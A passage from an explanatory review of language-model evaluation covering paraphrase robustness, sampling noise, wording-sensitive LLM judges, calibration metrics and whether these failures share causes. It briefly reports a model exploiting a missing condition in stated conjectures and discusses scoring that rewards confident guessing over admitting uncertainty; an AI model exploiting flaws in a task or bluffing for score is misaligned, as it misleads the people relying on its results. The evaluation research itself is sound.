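This is a straight line in a, so the correlation would be perfect even if all the models were equally fragile. BenchDrift's averages imply that L is about 0.77 and G about 0.71, which would give the line a slope of 1.48. The actual slope was 1.08, partly because stronger models tended to lose a smaller share of their correct answers. On GSM8K, for example, GPT-OSS-20B lost 60% of its correct answers on at least one rewording, while the much weaker Mistral-7B lost 94%, so the stronger model was more robust by that measure.

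### Did the rewording keep the meaning?

If a paraphrase changes a question's meaning, a changed answer may be correct. Researchers usually have a language model write the paraphrases. For *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific data analysis, researchers inspected 50 paraphrases from each of three models. GPT-OSS 20B kept the meaning in 96% of cases, Qwen3 4B in 78% and Gemma 3 27B in 62%. At least 94% of each model's paraphrases were fluent, so testers can't rely on fluency to identify the ones that changed the meaning.

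Some paraphrasing errors are subtle. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) gives the example of a question that asks which two terms describe weather. A model paraphrased the option "wind direction and amount of erosion" as "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows", which refers to the same things but no longer consists of two terms. Automatic checks also miss errors that are more obvious. According to *SPARTA* (2025), language models often accept paraphrases that are too long or abstract, including some that resemble riddles.

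Even a low rate of faulty rewordings matters for worst-case accuracy, because they accumulate across a question's versions just as a model's failures do. If each rewording has an independent 5% chance of changing the meaning, 34% of questions with eight rewordings will have at least one faulty version, as will 64% of questions with 20. Human annotators disagreed with a few percent of the paraphrases that Faghih and colleagues checked, so errors on this scale are possible even in a careful study.

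Studies also define a valid rewording differently. Romanou and colleagues accept a change if the correct answer stays the same and no necessary information is lost, and 99.8% of the cases they checked met that standard. Thakur and colleagues similarly ask whether a new reader would reach the same answer. A question rewritten as a riddle could meet either standard and be much harder to understand. A model that fails on the riddle has failed on something a user might write, but the cause may be the added difficulty rather than sensitivity to wording. Testing people on the same rewordings would help to distinguish these causes.

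Paraphrases can also make a model look more robust than it is. Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrases may have hurt performance less than typos in their tests because the paraphrases were written by language models, which standardize the text they rewrite. Users' phrasing is more varied, and models might handle it less well.

### Would the answer have changed anyway?

A model can change its answer even when the prompt stays the same. In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) measured this by giving models the same prompts with five random seeds at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that makes the model choose its words partly at random. On MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1 405B gave the same answer in 83.3% of pairs of runs, and in all five runs on 73.4% of the questions, though its accuracy barely changed.

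If a tester used the same settings and asked each question once in each of two wordings, about 17% of the answers would differ even if wording had no effect. Some of those differences would be between two wrong answers, so fewer than 17% would be flips. The baseline also depends on the questions. On the easiest level of MATH problems, 85% of answers were identical across the seeds, compared with 29.6% on the hardest. The baseline therefore has to come from the same questions that the study rewords, because one from an easier set would be too low.

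Turning off random sampling reduces this noise but doesn't remove it, as *ReasonBENCH* (2025) confirms for several reasoning methods. A stable total score also doesn't show that the noise is small. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), five runs with identical prompts gave total scores that differed by only 0.2 to 1.6 points, but the answers to individual questions could have varied more.

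*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that 10% to 34% of the variance in outputs came from repeated sampling of the same model and prompt. If a tester takes only one sample from each prompt, this variance looks like an effect of the prompt or the model. Romanou and colleagues attribute up to half of some models' variance in correctness to changes in the prompt, but they treat this figure as an upper bound because they collected only one answer for each version of a prompt.

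A tester can separate the two effects by asking each question at least twice in each wording. Let p be the chance that the model answers one wording correctly and q the chance for the other. With independent runs,

disagreement between wordings = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

average disagreement within a wording = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

Subtracting the second from the first leaves (p − q)², which is zero only if both wordings give the same chance of a correct answer. A positive average difference over many questions is therefore evidence of a real wording effect.

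A model's answers may disagree only slightly more between two wordings than between repeated runs of the same wording, even when wording has a large effect on accuracy. If the model is right 70% of the time on one wording and 30% of the time on the other, its answers disagree 58% of the time between wordings and 42% within them, a difference of 16 points. The difference would be 100 points if the model were always right on one wording and always wrong on the other. Random variation can therefore hide sensitivity as well as imitate it, so a tester should report both rates of disagreement instead of only the difference.

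Chance explains some flips in studies without a baseline, but not the whole effect. In the follow-up study by Faghih and colleagues, rewording still caused more disagreement than repeated runs did in nearly every comparison.

### Is the judge sensitive to wording too?

A language model judge that replaces a rigid scorer may itself be sensitive to wording, because its instructions are also worded in a particular way. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) had 25 judges assess each of 880 items four times, twice with one instruction and twice with a reworded one. For example, one instruction asked "Is this statement factually correct?" and another asked "Is the following statement accurate?" They then subtracted each judge's agreement with itself on identical prompts from its agreement across the two wordings.

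| Judge's task | Agreement lost through rewording |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is factually correct | 5.7 points |
| Choose the response that people preferred | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant passage | 3.4 points |

Judges from the same company tend to behave alike, so 25 judges provide less evidence than 25 independent ones would. After allowing for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues could show a loss of more than two points, their threshold for practical importance, only for coherence and factual correctness. Much of the effect on coherence came from the width of the five-point scale, as the coherence loss fell to 7.4 points when they reduced the ratings to high or low.

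The results also show how noise can hide sensitivity. One version of DeepSeek's V4 Flash gave the same coherence rating 62.8% of the time across wordings and 63.0% on identical prompts, so rewording seemed to have almost no effect. Llama 3 8B always gave the same rating on identical prompts, but did so only 66.8% of the time on reworded ones. The two judges were about equally inconsistent across wordings, but their sensitivity scores were at opposite ends of the range. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret a result if the judge's agreement on identical prompts is below 90%.

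Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) report larger effects in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They gave five models five versions of each judging instruction and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa. With a fixed instruction and almost no random sampling, agreement was 0.89. With reworded instructions, it averaged 0.40 in the detailed results, although the paper also gives a figure of 0.24. People using the same reworded instructions reached 0.80, so differences in meaning are unlikely to explain most of the drop.

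Random sampling made as much difference as rewording did. At a temperature of 0.7, agreement between runs of the same instruction was only 0.39. If a study ran each reworded instruction only once at that setting, this noise could easily be mistaken for an effect of the wording.

These findings weaken Hua and colleagues' case less than they might seem to, because their judge only had to decide whether an answer matched a reference, whereas the judges in *JudgeSense* had no reference answer for factual correctness. In the closest task in Subasic and colleagues' study, judges rated answers from 1 to 5 against a reference. Agreement averaged 0.47 but ranged from 0.20 for Qwen3-VL to 0.85 for GPT-OSS-120B, so a suitable judge can be fairly stable. Hua and colleagues also repeated the ARC-Challenge test with GPT-4o-mini as judge and got nearly the same accuracies. The main exception was Gemini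 2.0 Flash, whose standard deviation across templates was 2.0 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

The wording of a judge's instructions can still affect which model appears better. Subasic and colleagues had a judge score four models on 100 questions from SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark. The models' positions in the ranking changed in 43.3% of comparisons between judging instructions. On one set of everyday dialogues, the ranking never changed.

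### Controls for a paraphrase study

Before blaming the model when its answer changes with the wording, researchers need at least two answers to the original question and two to each rewording, all collected with the same settings. They can then measure how much the answers vary at random when the wording stays the same. Repeating each question doubles the number of answers needed, so researchers may do better to test fewer rewordings and repeat each one.

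People also need to check the rewordings. Checking only those that changed the model's result would save time, but it would miss faulty rewordings where the model's answer still matched the answer key, so the check should include a random sample of the others. It should also use an explicit standard for a valid rewording, because a rewording can keep the same correct answer while changing the question's meaning or difficulty.

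The scorer should accept any correct form of an answer, and its instructions should stay the same for every wording of the question. People should mark a sample of the answers without knowing which wording produced them. If the scorer is a language model, researchers should have it score some answers again, with both identical and reworded instructions, to see whether the flips remain.

Finally, researchers should report the number of wordings behind any worst-case figure and use the same number for every question. They should also report the answers that become wrong after rewording as a share of those that were originally correct, and the answers that become correct as a share of those that were originally wrong, so that a model's starting accuracy doesn't determine how fragile it looks.

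## Can a model be accurate and still misjudge its own certainty?

Accuracy depends only on which answers a model gives, so a model can be accurate and still badly misjudge its own certainty. The overconfident model from the first section would have had the same benchmark score if it had stated 90% or even 30% confidence in every answer instead of 99%.

A model is perfectly calibrated if its confidence always matches how often it is right. Let C be the model's confidence in an answer, and let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Perfect calibration then means that

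P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c

for every confidence level c that the model uses. The definition applies to groups of answers and not to single ones. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out, a model that always gives 70% and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't help anyone find the wrong answers.

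### Confidence in probabilities and in words

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer:

p(answer | question) = p(y₁ | question) × p(y₂ | question, y₁) × …

where y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens. If an answer has ten tokens with a probability of 0.95 each, its probability is only 0.60. Researchers often correct for length by taking the tenth root, which gives 0.95 again, and the choice between these figures can decide whether a model looks underconfident or overconfident. A model may also divide its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", so the probability of one wording can be much lower than the probability of the answer it expresses.

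A tester can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any model, even if its developer doesn't reveal token probabilities, and a stated percentage is closer to what users see. Users also judge a model's confidence by its behaviour, such as whether it hedges or declines to answer.

A model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or vice versa. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that the token probabilities of base models, which have only learned to predict text, are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Training a model to follow instructions and please human raters tends to worsen the calibration of these probabilities, even when accuracy improves. After this training, a model's stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than its token probabilities.

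Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the source of such mismatches inside three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fitted one linear formula to predict, from a model's internal activations, how often it answers a question correctly, and another to predict the confidence it states. Both worked fairly well, but they used nearly perpendicular directions in the activations, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction). Miao and Ungar conclude that the models carry information about their likely errors but fail to express it.

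The low similarity is weak evidence by itself, because most pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Stronger evidence comes from a more practical test, in which adjusting each model's stated confidence to match the estimate from its activations improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

### Changing the confidence and keeping the answers

A standard method called temperature scaling shows how loosely accuracy and confidence are connected. On a multiple-choice question, a model produces a score zᵢ for each option i and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by a number T first:

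pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the scores for four options are 3, 1, 0 and 0. The top option gets a probability of 81% if T is 1, 55% if T is 2, and 98% if T is 0.5. It stays the top option because dividing the scores by a positive number doesn't change their order. Unless all the options for a question have the same score, changing T changes the model's confidence in its answer without changing the answer.

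Guo, Pleiss, Sun and Weinberger recommended temperature scaling for overconfident neural networks in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). Developers choose T on data that they kept out of training, so that the probabilities fit the outcomes as well as possible. (The temperature setting mentioned in the previous section divides scores in the same way, but there the model draws its words at random from the new probabilities, which can change the answer.)

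Every value of T gives another model in F*, the set of equally accurate models described in the second section. Held-out accuracy therefore can't show which value gives the best calibration.

### Three models with 90% accuracy

Researchers commonly use three measures of confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts a model's n answers into bins by confidence, such as 80% to 90%, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence over the bins:

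ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × | accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m |

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m. The Brier score uses each answer separately. If cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, then

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better for both. AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means confidence doesn't help tell them apart, and 1 means it separates them completely.

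Here are the results for three models that each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly:

| Model | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 90% | 0.9 on every answer | 0 | 0.090 | 0.5 |
| Constant 99% | 0.99 on every answer | 0.09 | 0.098 | 0.5 |
| Two-level | 1.0 on 800 answers, all right; 0.5 on 200 answers, half of them right | 0 | 0.050 | 0.94 |

The AUROC compares each of the two-level model's 900 right answers with each of its 100 wrong ones, which makes 90,000 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 80,000 pairs, and the two answers have the same confidence in the other 10,000. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 85,000 / 90,000, or about 0.94.

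Two of these models have an ECE of 0, but they aren't equally useful. Someone who checks the 200 answers that the two-level model gives with 50% confidence will find all 100 mistakes. The constant-90% model gives every answer the same confidence, so finding all its mistakes means checking all 1,000 answers. A developer who knows a model's accuracy on a set of questions could get a perfect ECE on those questions by reporting that accuracy as the confidence for every answer.

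A model can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. If the two-level model's confidence levels were halved to 50% and 25%, its AUROC would still be 0.94, but its ECE would rise to 0.45.

The Brier score reflects both properties. If a is the model's accuracy and r(c) is the share of answers with confidence c that are right, then

Brier score = a(1 − a) + average of (c − r(c))² − average of (r(c) − a)²

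The first term is the score of a model whose confidence always equals its accuracy, which is 0.09 for a model with 90% accuracy. Poor calibration raises the score, by 0.008 for the constant-99% model. Separating the answers into groups with different accuracy lowers it, by 0.04 for the two-level model. A low Brier score can therefore come from high accuracy as well as from good confidence estimates, so it is best compared with a(1 − a).

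### How the bins affect ECE

ECE depends on how the tester sets the bin boundaries. Suppose a model gives 82% confidence on half of its answers and 98% on the other half, and is right 90% of the time in each half. With ten bins of equal width, the two halves fall into different bins. The model is underconfident by 8 points in the first and overconfident by 8 points in the second, so the ECE is 0.08. With five bins, both halves fall between 80% and 100%, where average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so the ECE is 0. The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is 0.096 in both cases.

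Narrower bins avoid this cancellation but add noise, because each bin holds fewer answers. If a bin holds 20 answers that each have a 90% chance of being right, its accuracy will differ from 90% by about 5 points on average. ECE counts gaps in both directions as errors, so these chance differences add up. Even a perfectly calibrated model will therefore have an ECE above 0 on a small test.

### Fifteen models on 200 questions

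*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures the confidence that models state in their answers. One of the researchers wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private. They cover spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, looking up words in well-known books ("What is the fifth word of Chapter Seven"), and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each of 15 models answered every question three times and gave the probability, from 0 to 100, that its answer was correct.

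Guessing at random among four options with a stated confidence of 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the models did worse than that, although all five answered more than half of the questions correctly. The last column here is a(1 − a), the Brier score each would get by always stating its own accuracy:

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its accuracy |
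|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The researchers stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. The top of the table gives only thin evidence for this, because Gemini and Claude Opus 4.6 tied on the Brier score to three decimal places, and their ECE differed by less than Gemini's variation between runs. The last column gives stronger evidence, because Claude reached the same Brier score with 40 fewer right answers per 600. Claude's confidence improved on giving every answer the same confidence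 by 0.079, compared with 0.040 for Gemini.

The clearest contrast is between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose accuracies were within half a point of each other, although Gemini's ECE was twice as high. Gemini's Brier score was also no better than if it had stated 69% confidence in every answer, so its overconfidence cancelled any benefit from varying its confidence between answers.

Calibration also varied with the type of question. On questions about unknowable facts, the better models usually stated about 25% confidence but were right considerably more often. The human tester was right on 28%. The models may have found clues in the options, or some options may have been more plausible than others. If so, these questions test the use of shortcuts as well as calibration.

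Refusals affected the results too. Several OpenAI and Google models declined to quote from copyrighted books, and the researchers scored each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. Such a guess is perfectly calibrated, so a model that often refused got a moderate Brier score on those questions without estimating its confidence. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time. The comparison with people used one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question.

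### Forecasts for 100 open conjectures

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested a much stronger model on much harder problems. In August 2026 they asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions. The model gave a probability of success for each conjecture, then worked on all of them until 1 September, using web search, computation and many copies of itself in parallel.

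The researchers later excluded 13 problems. Eight had been solved before the forecasts, three didn't state a clear true-or-false question, and two had a condition missing from the written version, an omission the model had exploited. The model solved nine of the remaining 87, with computer-checked proofs. Solving nine open research problems is a considerable achievement, but the model's forecasts implied that it would solve about 54.

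| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The average forecast was 61.7% and the actual rate was 10.3%, which gives an ECE of 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have got by forecasting 50% for every problem. Yet its AUROC was 0.714, so a solved problem had a higher forecast than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. Of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more, 23.5% were solved, compared with 7.1% of the rest.

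The evidence of overconfidence is very strong, because getting only nine successes when 54 were expected is very unlikely to be chance. The evidence of discrimination is much weaker, because with so few successes the 95% margin on the AUROC is roughly 0.2 in either direction, and the true value could be barely above 0.5. The successes also weren't independent, since five of the nine came from two arguments, one that settled two linked problems and another that settled three.

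The model also chose the problems, so the study covers only forecasts of 50% or more. The model may have been less overconfident, or even underconfident, about the problems it left out. Khaitan and colleagues did not set a fixed budget for each problem, so the 10.3% isn't a success rate for a given amount of effort.

### Errors on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions. Its graders ask each model for its confidence and report a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. This metric squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares, and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE.

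The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report very low accuracy and high calibration error for the first models tested, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly, with a calibration error of 89%, and OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% with an error of 83%. GPT-5, which came out after the benchmark, scored 25.3% with an error of 50%.

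These figures exaggerate how overconfident the early models were in general, because the organizers accepted only questions that several leading models had failed. A perfectly calibrated model is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, but on a set containing only its mistakes from those answers, it would have 90% confidence and 0% accuracy. Errors in the answer key also exaggerate overconfidence, because the grader marks some correct, confident answers as wrong. The organizers have removed flagged errors several times, most recently in a September 2026 revision of the benchmark.

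On Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, the highest accuracy is now 54.8%, with a calibration error of 39%. The lower error may reflect higher accuracy rather than more caution. A model that always stated 94% confidence would have an error of 91% at GPT-4o's accuracy and 39% at the current leader's. GPT-5's result does show more caution, because its accuracy and error together imply an average confidence of at most about 75%.

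Two other entries on the leaderboard have almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but RMS calibration errors of 20% and 51%. The second is Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to a table of Scale AI's results in the online encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The same model had an ECE of only 0.086 on ConfidenceBench. ECE and RMS error are calculated differently, but an RMS error of 0.51 implies an ECE of at least 0.26 with the same bins, so the difference in formula can't explain the gap. A model with fairly good calibration on one set of questions can be badly overconfident on a harder set.

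### Why accuracy rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading benchmarks encourages overconfident answers. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this to a multiple-choice test, where a blank answer scores nothing but a wild guess may be right. A model with a chance p of being right can expect p points from answering and none from declining, so it should always answer to maximize its score. Kalai and colleagues imagine a Model A that says when it is uncertain and never invents an answer. Model B, which is the same except that it guesses whenever it is unsure,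 gets a higher accuracy score.

Qwen-3 8B is a real example. When it wrote its own paraphrases in the experiment described earlier, it gave slightly more correct answers and far more wrong ones, which is an improvement if only accuracy is measured.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, declining scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −λ. The expected score from answering is

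p − λ(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is greater than λ / (1 + λ). To make a model answer only when its chance of being right is above some threshold t, the grader sets t = λ / (1 + λ) and solves for λ:

λ = t / (1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75%, 4 points for 80% and 9 points for 90%. At a threshold of 0 there is no penalty, so the score is ordinary accuracy.

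The three models with 90% accuracy get very different scores under this rule, if each answers only when its stated confidence is above the threshold:

| Threshold | Penalty | Constant 90% | Constant 99% | Two-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 80% | 4 | 500 | 500 | 800 |
| 95% | 19 | 0 | −1,000 | 800 |

At a threshold of 80%, the constant models each answer every question and lose 400 points for their 100 mistakes, while the two-level model declines the 200 questions on which its confidence is below 80%. At 95%, the constant-90% model declines every question, but the constant-99% model still answers them all and loses far more on its mistakes than it gains on its 900 right answers.

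Kalai and colleagues want the designers of existing benchmarks to change their scoring. They think another specialized test of hallucination would achieve little as long as the main leaderboards still reward guessing. A version of the argument appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

The argument shows what accuracy scoring rewards, but not how much of today's overconfidence that scoring causes. Developers can train models with different rewards from those used in public benchmarks, and according to the paper, some errors arise before any grading. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the paper's analysis predicts that a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

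*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) adopts the penalty for systems that look up documents before answering. It deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 80%, and reports the result alongside ordinary accuracy. The systems' providers don't know about the penalty, so the score shows how a product behaves as sold, but it can't separate poor calibration from a different policy about when to answer. For example, if a system correctly estimates a 60% chance of being right and answers because its developers set the threshold at 50%, it loses points on average even though its estimate is correct.

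A single threshold also tests confidence at only one level. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose leaving accuracy as it is and adding a calibration score to every results table, which they regard as compatible with penalties. Few developers do this. The two researchers reviewed reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but none on calibration. They describe the review as an illustration and may have missed some cases. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 included calibration, but later releases didn't.

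### Training models to state their confidence

Developers can also reward good confidence during training. One method, which Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, examine, gives the model a reward of

z − (c − z)²

for each answer, where c is its stated confidence and z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is the accuracy reward minus the Brier penalty. It is closely related to the threshold scores above. Suppose a grader multiplies those scores by 1 − t, so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one costs t, and then averages them over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A model that answers whenever c is above t will get exactly half of this reward. Training on it therefore encourages sensible decisions at every threshold instead of one.

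When Wang and colleagues used the reward to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, it improved calibration (ECE fell) but not discrimination (AUROC didn't rise). They trace this to how the model stated its confidence before training. Qwen3-8B and two other models gave confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning acts only on responses the model produces, so a model that almost never states 20% confidence gets almost no feedback on doing so. The trained model mostly moved between a few high values, which was enough to bring its average confidence closer to its accuracy. On a harder set of problems, its success rate was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

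The researchers' remedy is to teach the model a wider range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each training question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If the model solves a problem in 30 of 50 attempts, the target is 80% for a right answer and 30% for a wrong one. They then fine-tune the model on equal numbers of examples at each confidence level. Adding this stage improved calibration and discrimination for all five training methods they tried, across 16 benchmarks, with little change in accuracy.

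Such improvements may not carry over to unfamiliar subjects. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models to predict whether they would answer factual multiple-choice questions correctly. On questions close to the training data, the models' confidence followed their actual accuracy. In other subjects, it followed consistency instead, meaning how strongly a model favoured one answer over the others. Consistency is often a reasonable guide to accuracy, since a model that is guessing tends to spread its answers. But a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is also consistent, so such training may leave it confident in that mistake.

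## Are these three failures or one?

Shortcuts, wording sensitivity and poor calibration might be separate in three senses. They are logically independent if a model can have any one of them without the other two, statistically independent if a model's result on one doesn't help predict its result on another, and causally independent if fixing one leaves the others unchanged. Failures can be independent in one sense and linked in another. Height and weight, for example, are statistically linked because taller people tend to be heavier, but a person can be tall and light, and losing weight doesn't make anyone shorter.

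### Each failure can occur alone

A model can depend entirely on a shortcut without being sensitive to rewording or poorly calibrated. In the 3D-reasoning task described earlier, the correct option was always the middle one, so a model that always chose it would score 100%. Rewording would never change its answers, and it would be perfectly calibrated on that task if it stated 100% confidence. Chandak and colleagues' classifier, which saw only the answer options, used a weaker shortcut and got 41% of MMLU-Pro questions right. Rewording the questions could not change its answers either, and its ECE would be 0 if it stated 41% confidence in every answer.

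Overconfidence can also occur alone. Suppose a model gives accurate, consistent answers and is well calibrated. Dividing its option scores by a temperature below 1 makes it overconfident without changing any of its answers.

Wording sensitivity is harder to separate from shortcuts, because a model that answers two wordings differently must be responding to something on the surface of the text. Whether that counts as a shortcut depends on the definition. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the term only when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation, a correlation between an irrelevant feature and the correct answer. Under this definition, a surface feature that doesn't predict the answer can't be a shortcut.

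A program could store the correct answer to every question, convert the exact text of each question into a number, and give a wrong answer whenever that number ends in 7. It would answer about 90% of questions correctly in any one wording, but if each question were asked in five wordings, it would answer only about 59% of them correctly every time. It would be calibrated if it always stated 90% confidence, and it would use no shortcut, because the last digit has no connection with the correct answer. A model can therefore be sensitive to wording without being miscalibrated or using shortcuts. To describe such a model, we have to mention surface features of the text, but not cues to the answer.

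Real models may be sensitive for a similar reason. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat a language model as a function f that turns a prompt's representation x into the log probability of the next token. If a paraphrase has the representation x′, then to a first approximation

| f(x′) − f(x) | ≤ ‖∇f(x)‖ × ‖x′ − x‖

The first factor on the right is how steeply the output changes near x, and the second is the distance between the two representations. Smaller neural networks tend to keep this distance small for similar inputs. Liu and Chu find that large language models spread similar inputs apart, so the limit on how much the two outputs can differ is too high to keep them alike. A high limit does not make the outputs differ, but Liu and Chu also report that it correlates strongly with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. This explanation does not require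 the wording to contain a clue to the answer.

### The case for a common cause

Shortcuts and wording sensitivity are both failures of invariance, an idea that *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) makes precise. Let X(z) and X(z′) be two versions of an input that differ only through an attribute z that should not matter. A model f is invariant if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for every such pair. If z is the background of a photograph, a classifier that identifies cows by the grass fails this requirement. If z is the wording of a question, so does a model that answers a paraphrase differently.

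One fault can produce both failures when the cue is part of the wording. A model that labels sentence pairs as contradictions because they contain "not" may change its answer when someone replaces "did not sleep" with "stayed awake". But lost cues probably don't explain most flips. If they did, models would lose many more correct answers than they gained from rewording, and Faghih and colleagues found that the losses and gains largely cancelled out.

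A model that is invariant to one attribute also isn't necessarily invariant to another. The model that always chooses the middle option is unaffected by wording but fails when someone reorders the options. The 2021 paper warns that a method that handles spurious correlations in data with one causal structure may work badly on data with another.

Calibration is a different kind of requirement, since a model that states 99% confidence in everything is perfectly invariant. It is connected to shortcuts because a shortcut that stops working leaves a model confident and wrong. Take the classifier that tells cows from camels by the background, and suppose it states 99% confidence in every answer. It is right on 99% of the test photographs, so its ECE there is 0. If conflict cases make up a share s of some new photographs, its accuracy on them is 1 − s, and

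overconfidence = 0.99 − (1 − s) = s − 0.01

With half of the new photographs in conflict, it is overconfident by 49 points. Its calibration depended on the same association as its accuracy.

This suggests a way to detect shortcuts. In the example, a constant confidence of 99% can match the accuracy at only one value of s, so a second set of photographs with a different share of conflict cases would reveal the shortcut. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) proves a more general result for linear models with Gaussian data. Under a technical condition, a model that is calibrated on enough different data sources at once can't be relying on spurious correlations. The proof doesn't extend to language models, and even for linear models, calibration on a single benchmark doesn't guarantee this.

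An older study shows that a model can be well calibrated and still rely on shortcuts. In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) fine-tuned five language models of BERT's generation to classify text. On AG News, which sorts news stories by topic, 92% to 97% of the predictions relied on words strongly associated with the predicted label, yet every model had an ECE of 0.01. Their definition of a shortcut is broad, though, because it includes words such as "President", which are real evidence that a story is about world news.

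Bihani and Rayz also conclude that better-calibrated models rely more on shortcuts, but some of the figures behind this look wrong. On a two-way sentiment task, they report ECEs of 0.44 to 0.47 for models with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) of 90% to 95%. A model's confidence in its answer to a two-way question is at least 50%, so ECEs that high would require it to be barely above 50% confident in nearly all its correct answers.

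Wording sensitivity is also linked to overconfidence. If a model answers the same question differently when it is reworded, at most one of the two answers is right, so its accuracy over the two is at most 50%. If its average confidence is higher than that, it is overconfident on that question. It can still be calibrated overall, as the imaginary program is, because calibration averages over all the answers given with the same confidence.

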